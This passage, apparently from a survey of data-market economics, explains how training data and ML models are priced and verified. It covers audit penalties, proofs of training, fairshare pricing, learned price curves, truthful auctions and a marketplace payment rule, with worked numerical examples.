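The buyer can also understate the gain without inventing a number. If it trains once with the dataset and once without, a dataset that truly adds one point will miss the half-point threshold 24% of the time. If it makes four such comparisons and reports the worst, that figure rises to 67%. The buyer could also train on similar data from another supplier first, which would cut the measured gain from eight points to one in the earlier example of overlapping street photographs.

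*Agent-Designed Contracts* (2024) gives the example of a user who hires a company to train a model, with payment depending on the model's test error. That user receives the model and can test it. A data seller is in a weaker position because it normally never sees the buyer's model. If the parties cannot write any result into the contract, the buyer pays before seeing what the data does. Huang and colleagues analyse this situation, and their case for a single posted price applies to it.

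### Checking a result when neither side trusts the other

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry*, study the reverse problem, in which a seller of trained models may deliver a worse one than the buyer ordered. Before paying, the buyer can test the model on T examples of its own and accept it if it gets at least θ right. If the model's true accuracy is α, the chance that the buyer accepts it is

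Σ (T choose i) αⁱ (1 − α)^(T − i), summed from i = θ to T.

If a model must get at least eight of ten test examples right to pass, one that is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time passes 17% of the time. Li and colleagues show that the seller will deliver either the model the buyer ordered or the worst one it has.

If testing costs more than it could save, the buyer never tests and the seller always delivers the worst model. If the test is affordable but too weak to deter cheating, the seller still delivers the worst model and the buyer rejects it. If the test is both affordable and effective, the seller cheats some of the time and the buyer tests some of the time.

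Suppose a good model is worth $50,000 to the buyer and a bad one $10,000, and the price of the good one is $30,000. Supplying the good model costs the seller $8,000, supplying the bad one costs $2,000, and a perfectly accurate test costs the buyer $2,000. The formulas of Li and colleagues then reduce to

- chance that the seller cheats = test cost ÷ (price − value of the bad model) = 2,000 ÷ 20,000 = 10%
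- chance that the buyer tests = seller's saving from cheating ÷ (price − cost of the bad model) = 6,000 ÷ 28,000 = 21%.

If the test costs twice as much, the seller cheats twice as often. If the test wrongly rejects 5% of good models and passes 5% of bad ones, the seller cheats 15% of the time. The buyer's doubts also lower the most the seller can charge for the good model, from $50,000 if the buyer could see the model's quality to about $47,900 with the $2,000 test. If the test cost more than $10,000, no price for the good model would leave the buyer better off than walking away.

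Even when testing costs almost nothing, it deters a seller from delivering a bad model only if the buyer would act on a bad result. In an example by Li and colleagues, the good model is worth 1,000 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, while the bad one is worth 11 and costs 9. The buyer would still gain 1 by paying 10 for the bad model, so it has no reason to test or refuse it. The seller knows this and always delivers the bad model, so the buyer does best by ordering the bad model at 9.

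The same reasoning applies to data bonuses, except that the seller does the checking. A model buyer can refuse to pay if it catches cheating, but a data seller can't withhold data that the buyer has already trained on. The contract therefore also needs a penalty for hiding gains, because a buyer that would owe only the original bonus after an audit loses nothing by denying the gain.

Suppose the buyer owes the $20,000 bonus if the data helps, and the seller can check by paying $8,000 for an independent retraining. If this audit shows that the buyer lied, the buyer pays the seller the bonus plus a $20,000 penalty. Auditing at least half of all reports of no gain deters the buyer from lying. But audits are worthwhile for the seller only if at least 20% of those reports are false, because it collects $40,000 for each lie it catches. If the data has a 60% chance of helping, then in equilibrium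 the buyer conceals one gain in six. Raising the penalty to $60,000 would reduce audits to a quarter of the reports and concealed gains to about one in 14. With no penalty and a $5,000 bonus, the seller would never audit, so the buyer could always deny the gain.

### Proofs of training

Cryptography might allow an audit that does not expose the buyer's model. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, a developer makes a cryptographic commitment to its training data, which fixes the data without disclosing it. The developer then proves that a stated training procedure produced the model from that data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the data and the model's weights, and auditors can later ask for calculations on them.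 A buyer could use such a system to prove the test scores of two models, one trained with the seller's data and one without.

Generating a proof takes far more computation than the work it certifies. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), generating a proof for a small image classifier took 16.7 seconds, about 11 times as long as the original computation, and checking it took another 1.2 seconds. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a narrower proof, which shows that a developer trained a model on a particular authenticated dataset but not that the developer carried out the training correctly. Such a proof could support a fee for each model trained on the data, but not a bonus based on how much the model improves.

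A proof would not stop the buyer from choosing a favourable comparison either. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the developer forges the dataset it commits to. A buyer could also commit to genuine data and then pick training settings that suit the new data badly. The contract would have to fix the test, the baseline data, the training settings and the number of runs before the buyer sees any results. For most deals, an independent auditor working to the same terms would probably be simpler.

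### Fairshare pricing and seller exit

A seller can also stop selling to a buyer that it thinks pays too little. *Fairshare Data Pricing via Data Valuation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a pricing model around this threat. Sellers, such as people who write and label examples, set their prices first. Each buyer then chooses, within its budget, the datasets that bring it the greatest benefit after subtracting their price.

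Both sides see a data valuation score, which measures how much each dataset would improve a buyer's model, and a formula converts the score into money. The most a buyer will pay for another dataset is the smaller of its extra benefit and the money left in the buyer's budget. Zhang and colleagues prove that a seller's best price always equals the most that one of the buyers will pay. If one buyer would pay up to $5,000 and another up to $3,000, the seller earns $6,000 by charging $3,000, $5,000 by charging $5,000, and only $4,000 by charging $4,000.

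The seller's best price is the "fairshare" price. In the simulations, the chance that a seller stays for another period is the price it received divided by its fairshare price. A uniform low price therefore drives out the best sellers fastest. If every seller receives $100, a seller with ordinary data and a fairshare price of $200 has a 50% chance of staying, while a seller with excellent data and a fairshare price of $1,000 has a 10% chance.

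Zhang and colleagues illustrate what a buyer loses by underpaying with a dataset that is worth 2 units in each period and has a fairshare price of 1. The buyer values a gain in the next period at 95% of the same gain now. If a unit is $1,000, a buyer that pays the fairshare price earns $1,000 a period, worth $20,000 in total. A buyer that pays $500 earns $1,500 in the first period, but the seller has only a 50% chance of staying after each period, so the buyer's expected total is about $2,900. By the third period, the buyer paying the fairshare price has the higher expected total.

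The argument depends on the buyer keeping part of the benefit. With one buyer and one seller, the fairshare price is the smaller of the data's value and the buyer's budget. A buyer with ample money would pay the full value, gain nothing, and have no reason to care whether the seller stayed. The proof excludes this case by requiring the buyer to put enough weight on future periods. Under the simulations' exit rule and a next-period weight of 98%, the price can be at most 98% of the data's value.

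### The simulations

The main simulation has two buyers and ten sellers, and each seller offers 300 new examples in each of 100 periods. The buyers train open models with up to about a billion parameters on mathematics problems (MathQA), medical exam questions (MedQA), or questions about everyday physics (PIQA). Zhang and colleagues compared the fairshare price with half that price, a random lower price, and a fixed price of 10% of the average benefit.

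Sellers earned the most under fairshare pricing in all three subjects, and low prices drove sellers out of the market. Both buyers did worse under fairshare pricing at first. For the buyer with more money, it overtook the alternatives after 32 to 44 periods, sooner if the buyer gave future gains more weight.

The wait is long, probably because fairshare prices leave buyers little of the data's value. The richer buyer's budget was 95–100% of the total value of the data, so it kept only about 2.5% of that value per period. A buyer paying half price would keep 50% in the first period, 25% in the second, and so on as sellers left, for a total of about 100% of one period's value. At 2.5% per period, a buyer paying fairshare prices would need 40 periods to match that.

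The results also depend largely on the exit rule, which Zhang and colleagues assumed rather than measured among real annotators. Under that rule, fewer than one in ten sellers would be left after five periods at half price, and no newcomers replace those who leave. If an equally good seller replaced each one that left, the buyer in the earlier example would earn $1,500 a period forever by paying $500. The case for fairshare pricing is therefore strongest for scarce skills, such as medical expertise, and weakest for routine labelling that many people can do.

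In a separate experiment, buyers used different valuation methods to choose individual examples, then trained models on 2,000 or 4,000 of the examples they bought. Buyers that used word matching or gradients generally got better models than those that assigned equal or random values. The one-step alignment score described earlier gave the best balance of accuracy and cost.

### Can both sides predict the gain?

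Fairshare pricing assumes that buyers and sellers both see an accurate valuation. Zhang and colleagues compared the alignment score with the measured effect of a single training step on each example and found rank correlations of 0.54 for MathQA and 0.42 for PIQA. If these were ordinary correlations between normally distributed quantities, the score would reduce the typical forecasting error by only 16% for MathQA and 9% for PIQA. If dataset values had a standard deviation of $10,000, the buyer would still typically be off by about $8,400 for MathQA and $9,100 for PIQA.

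The true gain from a full training run is even harder to predict, because the effect of a single step leaves out the rest of training. In the Danish experiment by Zeng and colleagues, the one-step score did not predict the actual improvements. Zhang and colleagues did find that, as buyers bought more data, models trained on data chosen by the score became more like models trained on data chosen by the single-step measurement. This is more reassuring for a buyer choosing thousands of examples than for a seller pricing one dataset.

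Errors in the score could also drive sellers out of a market that treats them fairly. If the buyer correctly values a dataset at $10,000 and offers that much, but the score is $14,000, the seller will think the offer is low. Under the exit rule, the seller's chance of staying falls to 71%. In practice, the seller may not get a score, because calculating one requires the buyer's model and test examples.

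Zhang and colleagues also describe a royalty version for buyers that are unsure of the outcome or short of cash, in which the price is a share of the gain the data produces. Suppose a buyer earns $100,000 from its existing data and pays 20% of that in royalties, keeping $80,000. A new dataset would raise the total to $125,000. The buyer gains by adding it as long as total royalties stay below 36%, the rate at which it would again keep $80,000. The new seller could therefore earn up to $25,000, all of the extra gain. Neither side has to forecast that gain, but the buyer still measures and reports it, so the seller needs the right to audit.

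## Setting a seller's prices by watching who buys

A seller can copy a dataset for any number of buyers at almost no cost, so its profit depends mostly on the prices it sets. Suppose it has 10,000 records. Small buyers value 1,000 records at $300 and the full set at $400. Large buyers value 1,000 records at $300 and the full set at $1,000. If the seller charges $400 for the full set and sells nothing smaller, everybody buys and it earns $400 per buyer. If it charges $300 for 1,000 records and $1,000 for the full set, small buyers take the small pack and large buyers take the full set. (Large buyers gain nothing from either pack at these prices, so a real seller would charge slightly less than $1,000.)

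If a share s of buyers are large, the two-pack menu earns $300 + $700 × s per buyer, which is more than $400 only if more than one buyer in seven is large. No other prices earn more than the better of the two menus. To get more than $300 from a small buyer, the seller must offer the full set for $400 or less, and then no large buyer will pay more than that.

The seller has to learn the share of large buyers from its sales. If two of its first ten buyers are large, the two-pack menu looks better than the single price. But even if only 10% of all buyers were large, two or more of the first ten would be large about a quarter of the time, and at that share the two-pack menu earns $30 less per buyer.

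Refusals are harder to learn from than purchases. Suppose the visitors also include students, who value any number of records at $100, and charities, who value any number at $250. Both refuse the $300 pack, and the seller sees only that a visitor left without buying. Charities would buy a $250 pack but students would not, so the seller can't tell from the refusals whether to offer one.

### Price curves with few steps

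Chen, Huh and Kandasamy study this problem in *Learning to Price Homogeneous Data* (2024) for a seller whose records are interchangeable, so buyers care only about how many they get. Before each buyer arrives, the seller posts a price curve, which sets a price for each quantity, whoever the buyer is. The buyer chooses the quantity whose value to it most exceeds the price, or buys nothing if every quantity is priced above its value. The seller knows how much each type of buyer values each quantity, but not how common each type is.

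With 10,000 quantities and 100 possible prices for each, the seller could never check every price curve. But if there are m types of buyer, some curve with at most m price levels earns at least as much as any other curve on which the price never falls as quantity rises. Suppose small buyers take 1,000 records for $300 and large buyers take 5,000 for $600. Nobody buys the quantities in between, so the seller can raise the price of those quantities to $600 without losing a sale. It can also offer the full 10,000 records for $600, because extra copies cost it nothing and any buyer that moves up to the full set pays at least as much as before. The curve then has two price levels, $300 and $600.

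With 100 possible prices, there are about 50 million such two-level curves. Selling only in blocks of 1,000 records reduces this to about 45,000. Chen, Huh and Kandasamy show how coarse the blocks and prices can be if the seller accepts losing about ε in revenue, on a scale where the highest possible value is 1. In the table, N is the number of records, and the counts leave out constants and some logarithms.

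| Assumption about valuation curves | Price curves to consider |
|---|---|
| Value never falls as quantity grows | (N/ε)^m |
| Also, n extra records never add more than L × n/N to the value | (L/ε²)^m |
| Value never falls, and one more record adds at most J/n to a buyer that has n | (J/ε³)^m × (log N)^m |

The usual learning-curve formula, a − b·n^(−g), satisfies the last condition with J = b × g. The seller can then make the gaps between pack sizes grow in proportion to quantity, offering many small packs and few large ones.

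The method of Chen, Huh and Kandasamy rounds prices down by at least as much for larger packs as for smaller ones, so that no buyer moves to a smaller pack. If the seller rounds the small pack down from $300 to $290 but leaves the full set at $1,000, large buyers switch to the small pack and the seller loses $710 on each of them. If it also rounds the full set down to $980, they save $20 on the full set and only $10 on the small pack, so they stay.

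### Learning the mix of buyers

The seller's learning method adapts the upper-confidence-bound rule from the section on buying in rounds. The first buyer gets the full dataset free, which guarantees one observation of a buyer's type. After that, the seller estimates each type's share using only the rounds in which that type would have bought something. It can work out which rounds those are because it knows the valuation curves. If Tᵢ is the number of such rounds for type i and T is the total number of buyers it expects, the optimistic estimate is

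(share of those Tᵢ buyers who were type i) + √(ln T / Tᵢ).

The seller uses these estimates to calculate the revenue from each price curve on its list, then posts the curve with the highest total. A buyer type that doesn't buy at current prices keeps a large bonus, so curves that would sell to it get high revenue estimates until the seller has tried those curves.

The method requires the seller to learn a buyer's type after a purchase. Chen, Huh and Kandasamy suggest that the seller can see the type directly if buyers train their models on its platform, or can ask them in a questionnaire. With the two-pack menu, the seller can also tell the type from the pack a buyer chooses, but it can't do this at a single price of $400, because both types buy the same thing.

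One sale then gives the seller information about every curve on its list, because the seller can calculate what that buyer would have paid under each. If the seller learned about 45,000 curves separately, its regret bound over T buyers would be roughly √45,000 × √T, or about 210√T. Estimating the shares of m buyer types instead gives a bound of roughly m√T, or 2√T with two types. Both bounds leave out constants and logarithms. With 10,000 buyers and a highest value of $1,000, 2√T comes to about $20 of regret per buyer.

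The optimism can lose the seller money when there is nothing to explore. In the example, both menus sell to everyone, so the seller sees each buyer's type whichever menu it posts. If 10% of buyers are large and the seller expects 10,000 buyers in total, the bonus still makes the two-pack menu look better for about the first 2,560. The seller loses $30 on each, or about $77,000 out of a possible $4 million. A seller that used the average shares without the bonus would usually switch to the $400 price much sooner.

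### When the mix of buyers changes

The mix of buyers may change over time. For example, students might arrive in September and companies at the end of their budget year. Chen, Huh and Kandasamy therefore also consider buyers who arrive in any order, and measure regret against the best single price curve in hindsight.

The seller keeps a running total for each price curve on its list, starting from a small random amount, and posts the curve with the highest total. After a sale, it adds to each curve's total what that buyer would have paid under that curve. After a refusal, it doesn't know the buyer's type, so it considers every type that would have refused the posted curve and adds to each curve's total the sum of what those types would have paid under it.

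Suppose a visitor refuses the two-pack menu, which both students and charities would refuse. A curve that charges $100 for everything gets a $200 credit, because a student and a charity would each have paid $100. A curve that charges $250 gets a $250 credit, because only a charity would have paid that. The posted menu gets no credit. These credits are too high, since only one visitor left, but they lead the seller to try curves that might have made a sale.

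The regret bound for this method is about m^(3/2) × √T. If even the visitors who bought nothing revealed their types, the bound would be about √(mT), so not knowing those types multiplies it by m. In both cases, the average loss per buyer shrinks towards zero as T grows. Computing time is a bigger obstacle, because the number of curves grows exponentially with m, so the method suits a market with a handful of buyer types.

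### Auctions that teach the seller what to charge

A seller rarely knows its buyers' valuation curves. Chen, Huh and Kandasamy suggest that it could train common types of model on different amounts of its data and publish the results. This would show how much accuracy the data adds to each model, but not what a point of accuracy is worth to the buyer or how much similar data the buyer already holds. They leave the case where the seller doesn't know the curves to future work. *Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Heterogeneous Buyers* (2025) assumes the seller knows less at the start. Each product has a list of features, the buyer's value is a weighted sum of them plus noise, and the seller has to learn from purchases how much buyers value each feature.

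Another approach is to ask buyers what they would pay, in a way that makes honesty their best strategy. *Learn then Decide* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Maximum Auction-to-Posted Price mechanism (MAPP), an auction followed by a posted price. It is meant for a seller that releases one dataset after another, such as a question-and-answer site that sells successive batches of its users' posts. Each release has some buyers waiting and others who arrive later.

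In the auction, the seller divides the bidders at random into two groups. It uses each group's bids to work out the most profitable price and charges that price to the other group. Suppose the bids in the first group are $200, $400, $500 and $900, and those in the second are $300, $450, $600 and $700. A price of $400 earns the most from the first group's bids (three sales, $1,200), and $450 earns the most from the second group's (three sales, $1,350). The seller therefore charges the first group $450, and the bidders at $500 and $900 buy. It charges the second group $400, and three of them buy. Later buyers pay the higher of the two prices, $450. (In the full method, the seller first smooths the bids into an estimated distribution of values.)

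A bidder can't change the price it faces, because that price comes only from the other group's bids. If the bidder who values the data at $500 bids $300, it still faces $450 and doesn't get the data. Waiting doesn't help either, since the posted price is never below the auction price. Gao, Xu and colleagues prove that honest bidding is every buyer's best strategy and that nobody loses by taking part.

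Protecting against waiting costs the seller some revenue. If it had used all eight bids, it would have charged $400 and sold six copies for $2,400 instead of five for $2,100. It would also have posted $400 to later buyers. When there are few bidders, the higher of two uncertain estimates will often be too high. The regret bounds don't include this loss, because the analysis ignores the split and sets the price from all the bids at once.

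### What MAPP guarantees, and how it performs

The main theorem shows that regret, the revenue lost per buyer, is at most proportional to the square of the largest error in the estimated density of buyers' values. Smoothing n bids for one dataset gives regret of at most about n^(−2/3). If the seller can also use bids for similar datasets it sold before, the bound falls to about 1/n. Eight times as many bids would cut the first bound to a quarter and the second to an eighth, ignoring logarithms.

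For a series of T datasets, the seller uses the first √T auctions to learn what the distributions have in common. In each later auction, it uses the new bids only to estimate how that dataset differs. The average regret then shrinks at about 1/√T. But to get the faster rate with 100 bids on a new dataset, the seller would need something like 100 earlier auctions with 1,000 bids each, and few sellers of training data have close to that many.

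Gao, Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated buyers, with 10 to 200 bidders per auction and four kinds of distribution, from markets of mostly middling buyers to ones where a few buyers had very high values. The version that used past bids had the lowest and steadiest regret throughout. Smoothing the current bids alone was competitive only with 200 bidders. Two methods built for selling a single item, one of them using a neural network, did worse, but Gao, Xu and colleagues had to adapt them to goods with unlimited copies and note that they don't suit this setting.

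Another test used real bids from a US government auction of radio-spectrum licences, with five types of licence for training and the sixth for testing. The methods ranked in the same order. But the test used the logarithm of each bid, rescaled to run from 1 to 10. For the test licences, 1 on this scale stands for about $1,000, 5.5 for about $900,000 and 10 for about $830 million. A price of 10 therefore counts as less than twice a price of 5.5, although it is about 900 times as high in dollars. The test shows that past bids help to estimate the shape of a new distribution, but gives little indication of how many dollars a seller would gain.

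The proof that buyers bid honestly also assumes that they leave after each sale. A laboratory that expects to buy every release might bid low now to lower later prices. *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (2025) limits how much any one bid can affect later prices by having the seller choose privately which bids to learn from.

### Bids compared with yes-or-no purchases

A seller who sees a buyer's honest bid knows how that buyer would respond to every price, but a purchase or refusal shows the response to only one. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many observations of each kind a seller needs to find a single price that earns within a fraction ε of the best possible revenue.

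Purchases alone can't guarantee this, however many the seller observes, because the seller doesn't know whether the data is worth dollars or millions of dollars to buyers. One honest bid solves this by giving the seller a rough starting price. The number of observations needed after that depends on how buyers' values are distributed. The table gives this number when ε is 10%, leaving out constant factors and the dependence on how certain the seller wants to be.

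| Distribution of buyers' values | Full values only | One full value, then purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Thin-tailed: as the price rises, each further dollar loses at least as large a share of the remaining buyers | 32 (ε^−1.5) | 100 (ε^−2) |
| A looser version of thin-tailed | 100 (ε^−2) | 1,000 (ε^−3) |
| Regular: each extra sale adds less revenue than the one before, but a few buyers may have very high values | 1,000 (ε^−3) | 1,000 (ε^−3) |
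| A looser version of regular | 1,000 (ε^−3) | 2,300 (ε^−3 × log 1/ε) |

Learning each buyer's full value therefore saves the most work in markets without extreme buyers. In a regular market, it reduces the work by at most a constant factor. This is probably because much of the revenue can come from rare buyers with very high values, and the seller has to wait for enough of them to appear no matter how much each one reveals.

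Combining the two kinds of evidence is less useful than one might expect. In the looser thin-tailed case, more bids steadily reduce the number of purchases needed. At ε = 1%, about 1,000 bids cut that number from a million to 100,000. In thin-tailed and regular markets, however, collecting a small fraction of the bids that would suffice on their own doesn't reduce the order of magnitude of purchases needed. A seller in such a market should either collect enough bids to set the price or ask for one bid and then experiment with posted prices.

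*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) studies how fast revenue improves in one fixed market as the seller learns more buyers' exact values. If some finite price is best, the gap between the seller's revenue and the best possible revenue shrinks at roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of values the seller has seen. Without any restriction on buyers' values, the gap can shrink arbitrarily slowly.

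Given these numbers, many of the largest data sales happen too rarely for sellers to learn prices by trial. A publisher that sells five archive licences a year would take 200 years to make 1,000 sales. The methods make more sense for a self-service marketplace with thousands of small customers, which may also collect more detailed feedback than whether a customer bought. *Trading Vector Data in Vector Databases* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a market where buyers pay for each search of a database and return a satisfaction score, and the seller adjusts both its prices and the thoroughness of the search.

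### When one price is enough

The seller has less to learn if the best menu is a single price for the complete dataset. As an earlier section explained, Huang and colleagues prove that this is the best menu under certain conditions. In their example, three kinds of firm want to improve a safety classifier. If each firm could use new data only as the seller recommends, the best menu would be the one below. The prices are based on a value of $10,000 for each point of accuracy.

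| Dataset | Wrongful flags corrected | Missed harms corrected | Price | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored to A | 20% | 40% | $100,000 | A (2.5%) |
| Tailored to B | 55% | 100% | $260,000 | B (37.5%) |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | $350,000 | C (60%) |

But any of these firms can retune its classifier to let everything through, as described earlier, and the dataset made for B then gives it a perfect classifier for $260,000. The seller therefore does best by selling only the complete dataset at $300,000. That is only about 3% less than the $310,000 per buyer that the menu above would have earned, so tailoring would have added little in this example even if buyers couldn't retune.

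The general proof starts with the buyers who have the least useful classifiers. One buyer's classifier lets everything through and another's flags everything. Either buyer could freely switch to the other's rule, so the seller can't offer them different deals. If the complete dataset costs $300,000, each buyer gains 50 points of accuracy, worth $500,000, and is $200,000 better off after paying.

A firm with a better classifier can always ignore it and act like these buyers, so it must end up at least as well off as they do. Buyers with useless classifiers end up, after paying, with the equivalent of 70% accuracy, so a firm whose classifier is 65% accurate must keep a gain of at least 5 points, or $50,000. At the single price, it gains 35 points, pays the equivalent of 30 and keeps exactly 5. Firms that are already more than 70% accurate buy nothing. So no menu could leave any buyer with a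 smaller gain than the single price does, given what the worst-equipped buyers receive.

Leaving buyers with less raises the seller's revenue only if, when both kinds of error grow by 1%, the number of buyers with those errors falls by no more than about 3%. An even spread of buyers satisfies this condition, but a market in which most firms have excellent classifiers and very few have poor ones might not. Huang and colleagues extend the result to classifiers with many categories, as long as buyers' own datasets share a clean core and differ in how their labels were corrupted.

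The seller should charge the price p that maximises p multiplied by the share of buyers whose errors cost them at least p, and it can learn that share from bids or purchases. The model also assumes that every buyer puts the same value on accuracy, that the seller can tailor data at no cost, and that the complete dataset removes every error, which no real dataset does. The theorem doesn't cover the opening example with small and large buyers, because that example has only two sharply different types instead of a continuous spread. A second price is worthwhile there if enough buyers are large.

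### Prices per record that rise with quantity

Many sellers have several datasets and charge by volume. Snowflake Marketplace lets providers charge per row or per query, and the data supplier Bright Data charges per thousand records. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that sets one price per record for each dataset and knows every buyer's value and budget. The best price for each dataset always equals some buyer's value for it, so the seller could try every combination of these values, but with 20 buyers and ten datasets there are about 10 trillion. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best revenue in every case, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP. Their fast methods guarantee about 63% of the best revenue, or half if the datasets arrive one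 at a time.

*Non-Linear Pricing Restores Tractability for a Data Seller* (2026), by the same team, shows that the problem becomes easy if the price per record can change with quantity. Suppose a seller has one dataset of 10,000 records. Each of nine small buyers values a record at $0.10 and has $900 to spend. One rich buyer values a record at $8.10 and has $9,000.

| Price per record | Nine small buyers pay | Rich buyer pays | Revenue |
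|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $8,100 | $1,000 | $9,100 |
| $8.10 | Nothing | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| $0.10 for the first 9,000, then $8.10 | $8,100 | $9,000 | $17,100 |

The rising price earns almost twice as much as the best single price per record, because every buyer spends its whole budget. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that no way of pricing each dataset by quantity beats the best set of prices in which the price per record never falls as quantity grows.

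The seller can find these prices quickly by deciding how many records to sell at each possible price, rather than picking one price for each dataset. Each buyer takes all the records priced at or below their value to it until its money runs out, so it pays the smaller of its budget and the total price of those records. Maximising the total payment is then a linear program, which standard software can solve. The best solution needs at most one price change per buyer across all the datasets, so with ten buyers and 100 datasets, at least 90 datasets would have a single price per record.

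Chaudhury and colleagues tried this on California housing records, divided into four datasets. Each buyer wanted to predict house prices in a different part of the state. Rising prices earned at most 1.1 times as much as the best constant prices, compared with almost twice as much in the constructed example. In such cases, the method is useful mainly because it lets the seller compute the prices at all.

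The result depends on each record being worth as much to a buyer as the one before, until the buyer runs out of money. Chaudhury and colleagues had to assume this for the housing data, because nobody knows how to find the best prices otherwise. When learning curves flatten, each additional record is worth less, and the best price per record may instead fall as the buyer takes more. In the opening example, the two-pack menu charges 30 cents each for the first 1,000 records and about 8 cents each for the other 9,000. Chaudhury and colleagues also assume that the seller knows every buyer's value and budget, which a real seller would first have to learn.

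### Buyers who combine purchases

When the price per record rises with the number bought, buyers are tempted to open several accounts and buy only the cheap records with each. If the seller sends each account a random 9,000 records, the rich buyer could use two accounts to get about 9,900 different records for $1,800, instead of paying $9,000 for the full set. A seller that uses this kind of pricing should deliver records to every account in the same fixed order, so that a second account gets only the same first 9,000.

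*Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies the wider problem of buyers who assemble an expensive product from cheap ones. If a seller charges $1,000 for a list of male customers, $1,000 for a list of female customers and $3,000 for both, nobody will pay the $3,000, because the two lists cost $2,000 separately. Buyers can do the same with deliberately degraded products. Suppose a seller offers a sales forecast with random error of variance 1 for $500, and one with variance 2 for $200. A buyer can get the cheaper forecast twice and average the two, which gives a variance of 1 for $400.

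Wu and colleagues measure what data is worth to a buyer by its instrumental value, described earlier. On this measure, a buyer may pass up an expensive product for a combination of cheaper ones that can't reproduce it but is nearly as useful for the buyer's purpose and costs much less. Checking every combination is hard, and Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best menu. But they give a workable method for markets with few types of buyer and few possible decisions.

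A seller that offers only the complete dataset leaves buyers no cheaper pieces to combine. Wu and colleagues also prove a tight limit on how far revenue from this approach can fall below the best possible. A seller that wants to keep a cheap, degraded version can add the random error once and sell every buyer the same copy, because buyers can average out the errors only if each purchase comes with new ones.

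## Running a marketplace with many buyers and sellers

A marketplace must decide what each buyer pays and how to share the money among the sellers, without knowing either side's figures. *A Marketplace for Data* gives a full set of rules for doing this. In its main example, the sellers are shops with minute-by-minute counts of their visitors. The buyer is the logistics company from the earlier section, which bids for accuracy because it can't tell which shops' counts will help.

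### From bid to payment

The market handles one buyer at a time.

1. It sets one price per point of accuracy, covering all its data, before the buyer arrives.
2. The buyer submits a prediction task, such as its past demand figures, and a bid per point.
3. If the bid is at least the price, the market uses the data at full quality. If the bid is lower, the market degrades the data, for example by blanking out entries at random. A bid of $60 against a price of $100 would leave 60% of the entries.
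4. The market trains a model, measures the gain on test examples and gives the buyer the predictions. The buyer never sees the data, so it can't copy it.
5. The buyer pays according to the gain.
6. The market divides the payment among the sellers and updates its price.

The payment is Myerson's rule, described earlier for sellers, applied to buyers. If G(z) is the gain a buyer would get by bidding z, the payment is

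bid × G(bid) − ∫ G(z) dz, with the integral running from 0 to the bid.

Suppose the price is $100 a point, the buyer bids $150, and the full-quality data adds 4 points. For bids below the price, the gain falls in a straight line to zero, so a bid of $50 would bring 2 points. The first term is $150 × 4 = $600. The integral is $200 for bids up to $100 plus $200 for bids from $100 to $150, or $400 in total, so the buyer pays $600 − $400 = $200. The table shows how two buyers would fare with other bids, one who values a point at $150 and one who values it at $60.

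| Bid per point | Gain in points | Payment | Profit if a point is worth $150 | Profit if a point is worth $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 1.6 | $32 | $208 | $64 |
| $60 | 2.4 | $72 | $288 | $72 |
| $80 | 3.2 | $128 | $352 | $64 |
| $100 | 4 | $200 | $400 | $40 |
| $150 | 4 | $200 | $400 | $40 |

Neither buyer can do better than bidding its true value. The rule charges for each extra slice of accuracy at the lowest bid that would have won it, so a buyer who bids truthfully gets every slice that costs less than its value to that buyer, and no others. Here a buyer must bid at least $100 a point to get full quality, but pays $50 a point on average because the slices cost between nothing and $100 a point. Agarwal and colleagues show that a truthful payment rule exists only if a higher bid never lowers the model's accuracy.

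Serving low bidders costs the market money. If it refused every bid below $100, it would lose the $72 from the second buyer, but the first would pay $400 instead of $200. The loss from serving low bidders is larger when learning curves flatten. If the gain grew with the square root of the bid, a bid of $25 would bring half the full gain, and the first buyer would pay about $133. The paper leaves the best way of degrading data to future work.

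### Learning the price

To set its price, the market uses multiplicative weights, a standard method for learning which of several fixed options does best. It lists candidate prices, gives each a weight of 1, and draws a price at random for each buyer, with chances proportional to the weights. After the buyer has bid, the market works out what that buyer would have paid at every candidate price. It then multiplies each price's weight by

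1 + δ × (payment at that price ÷ largest possible payment),

where δ is a learning rate. The table follows three candidate prices through two buyers, one bidding $150 and the next $60. Each could gain 4 points, the largest possible payment is $1,000, and δ is 0.5.

| Candidate price | Payment from the $150 bid | Payment from the $60 bid | Weight after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $100 | $100 | 1.103 |
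| $100 | $200 | $72 | 1.140 |
| $200 | $225 | $36 | 1.133 |

The $100 price is now the most likely to be drawn, but each price still has about a one-in-three chance, so it takes many buyers to learn much.

The paper bounds the average regret per buyer, measured against the best single price in hindsight. For N buyers, the bound is roughly the largest possible payment multiplied by √(log N / N). It holds for any buyers in any order and doesn't grow with the number of sellers. Going from 100 buyers to 10,000 cuts the bound about sevenfold.

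The largest possible payment can be much larger than a typical one, though. In the paper's scaling, it is the highest bid multiplied by a perfect gain, so a highest bid of $200 a point and a gain of 100 points make it $20,000. Leaving out constants, the bound would fall to $20 a buyer after about 17 million buyers. If the market's operator knew that no task could improve by more than five points, it could use $1,000 instead, and the bound would fall to $20 a buyer after about 25,000 buyers.

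A market with almost no regret may still earn little, because regret is measured against a benchmark that uses the same rule for degrading data. In the payment example, refusing low bids would double what the high bidder pays. The proof doesn't cover that rule because it requires revenue to change smoothly with the price, and the market's income from the $150 bidder would drop from $600 to nothing as the price passed $150.

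### Sellers who copy their data

The market divides each payment among the data sources according to their Shapley values, which it estimates by adding the sources in random orders. In the earlier example with three sources, A and B have identical records and split 10 points, and C gets 6.

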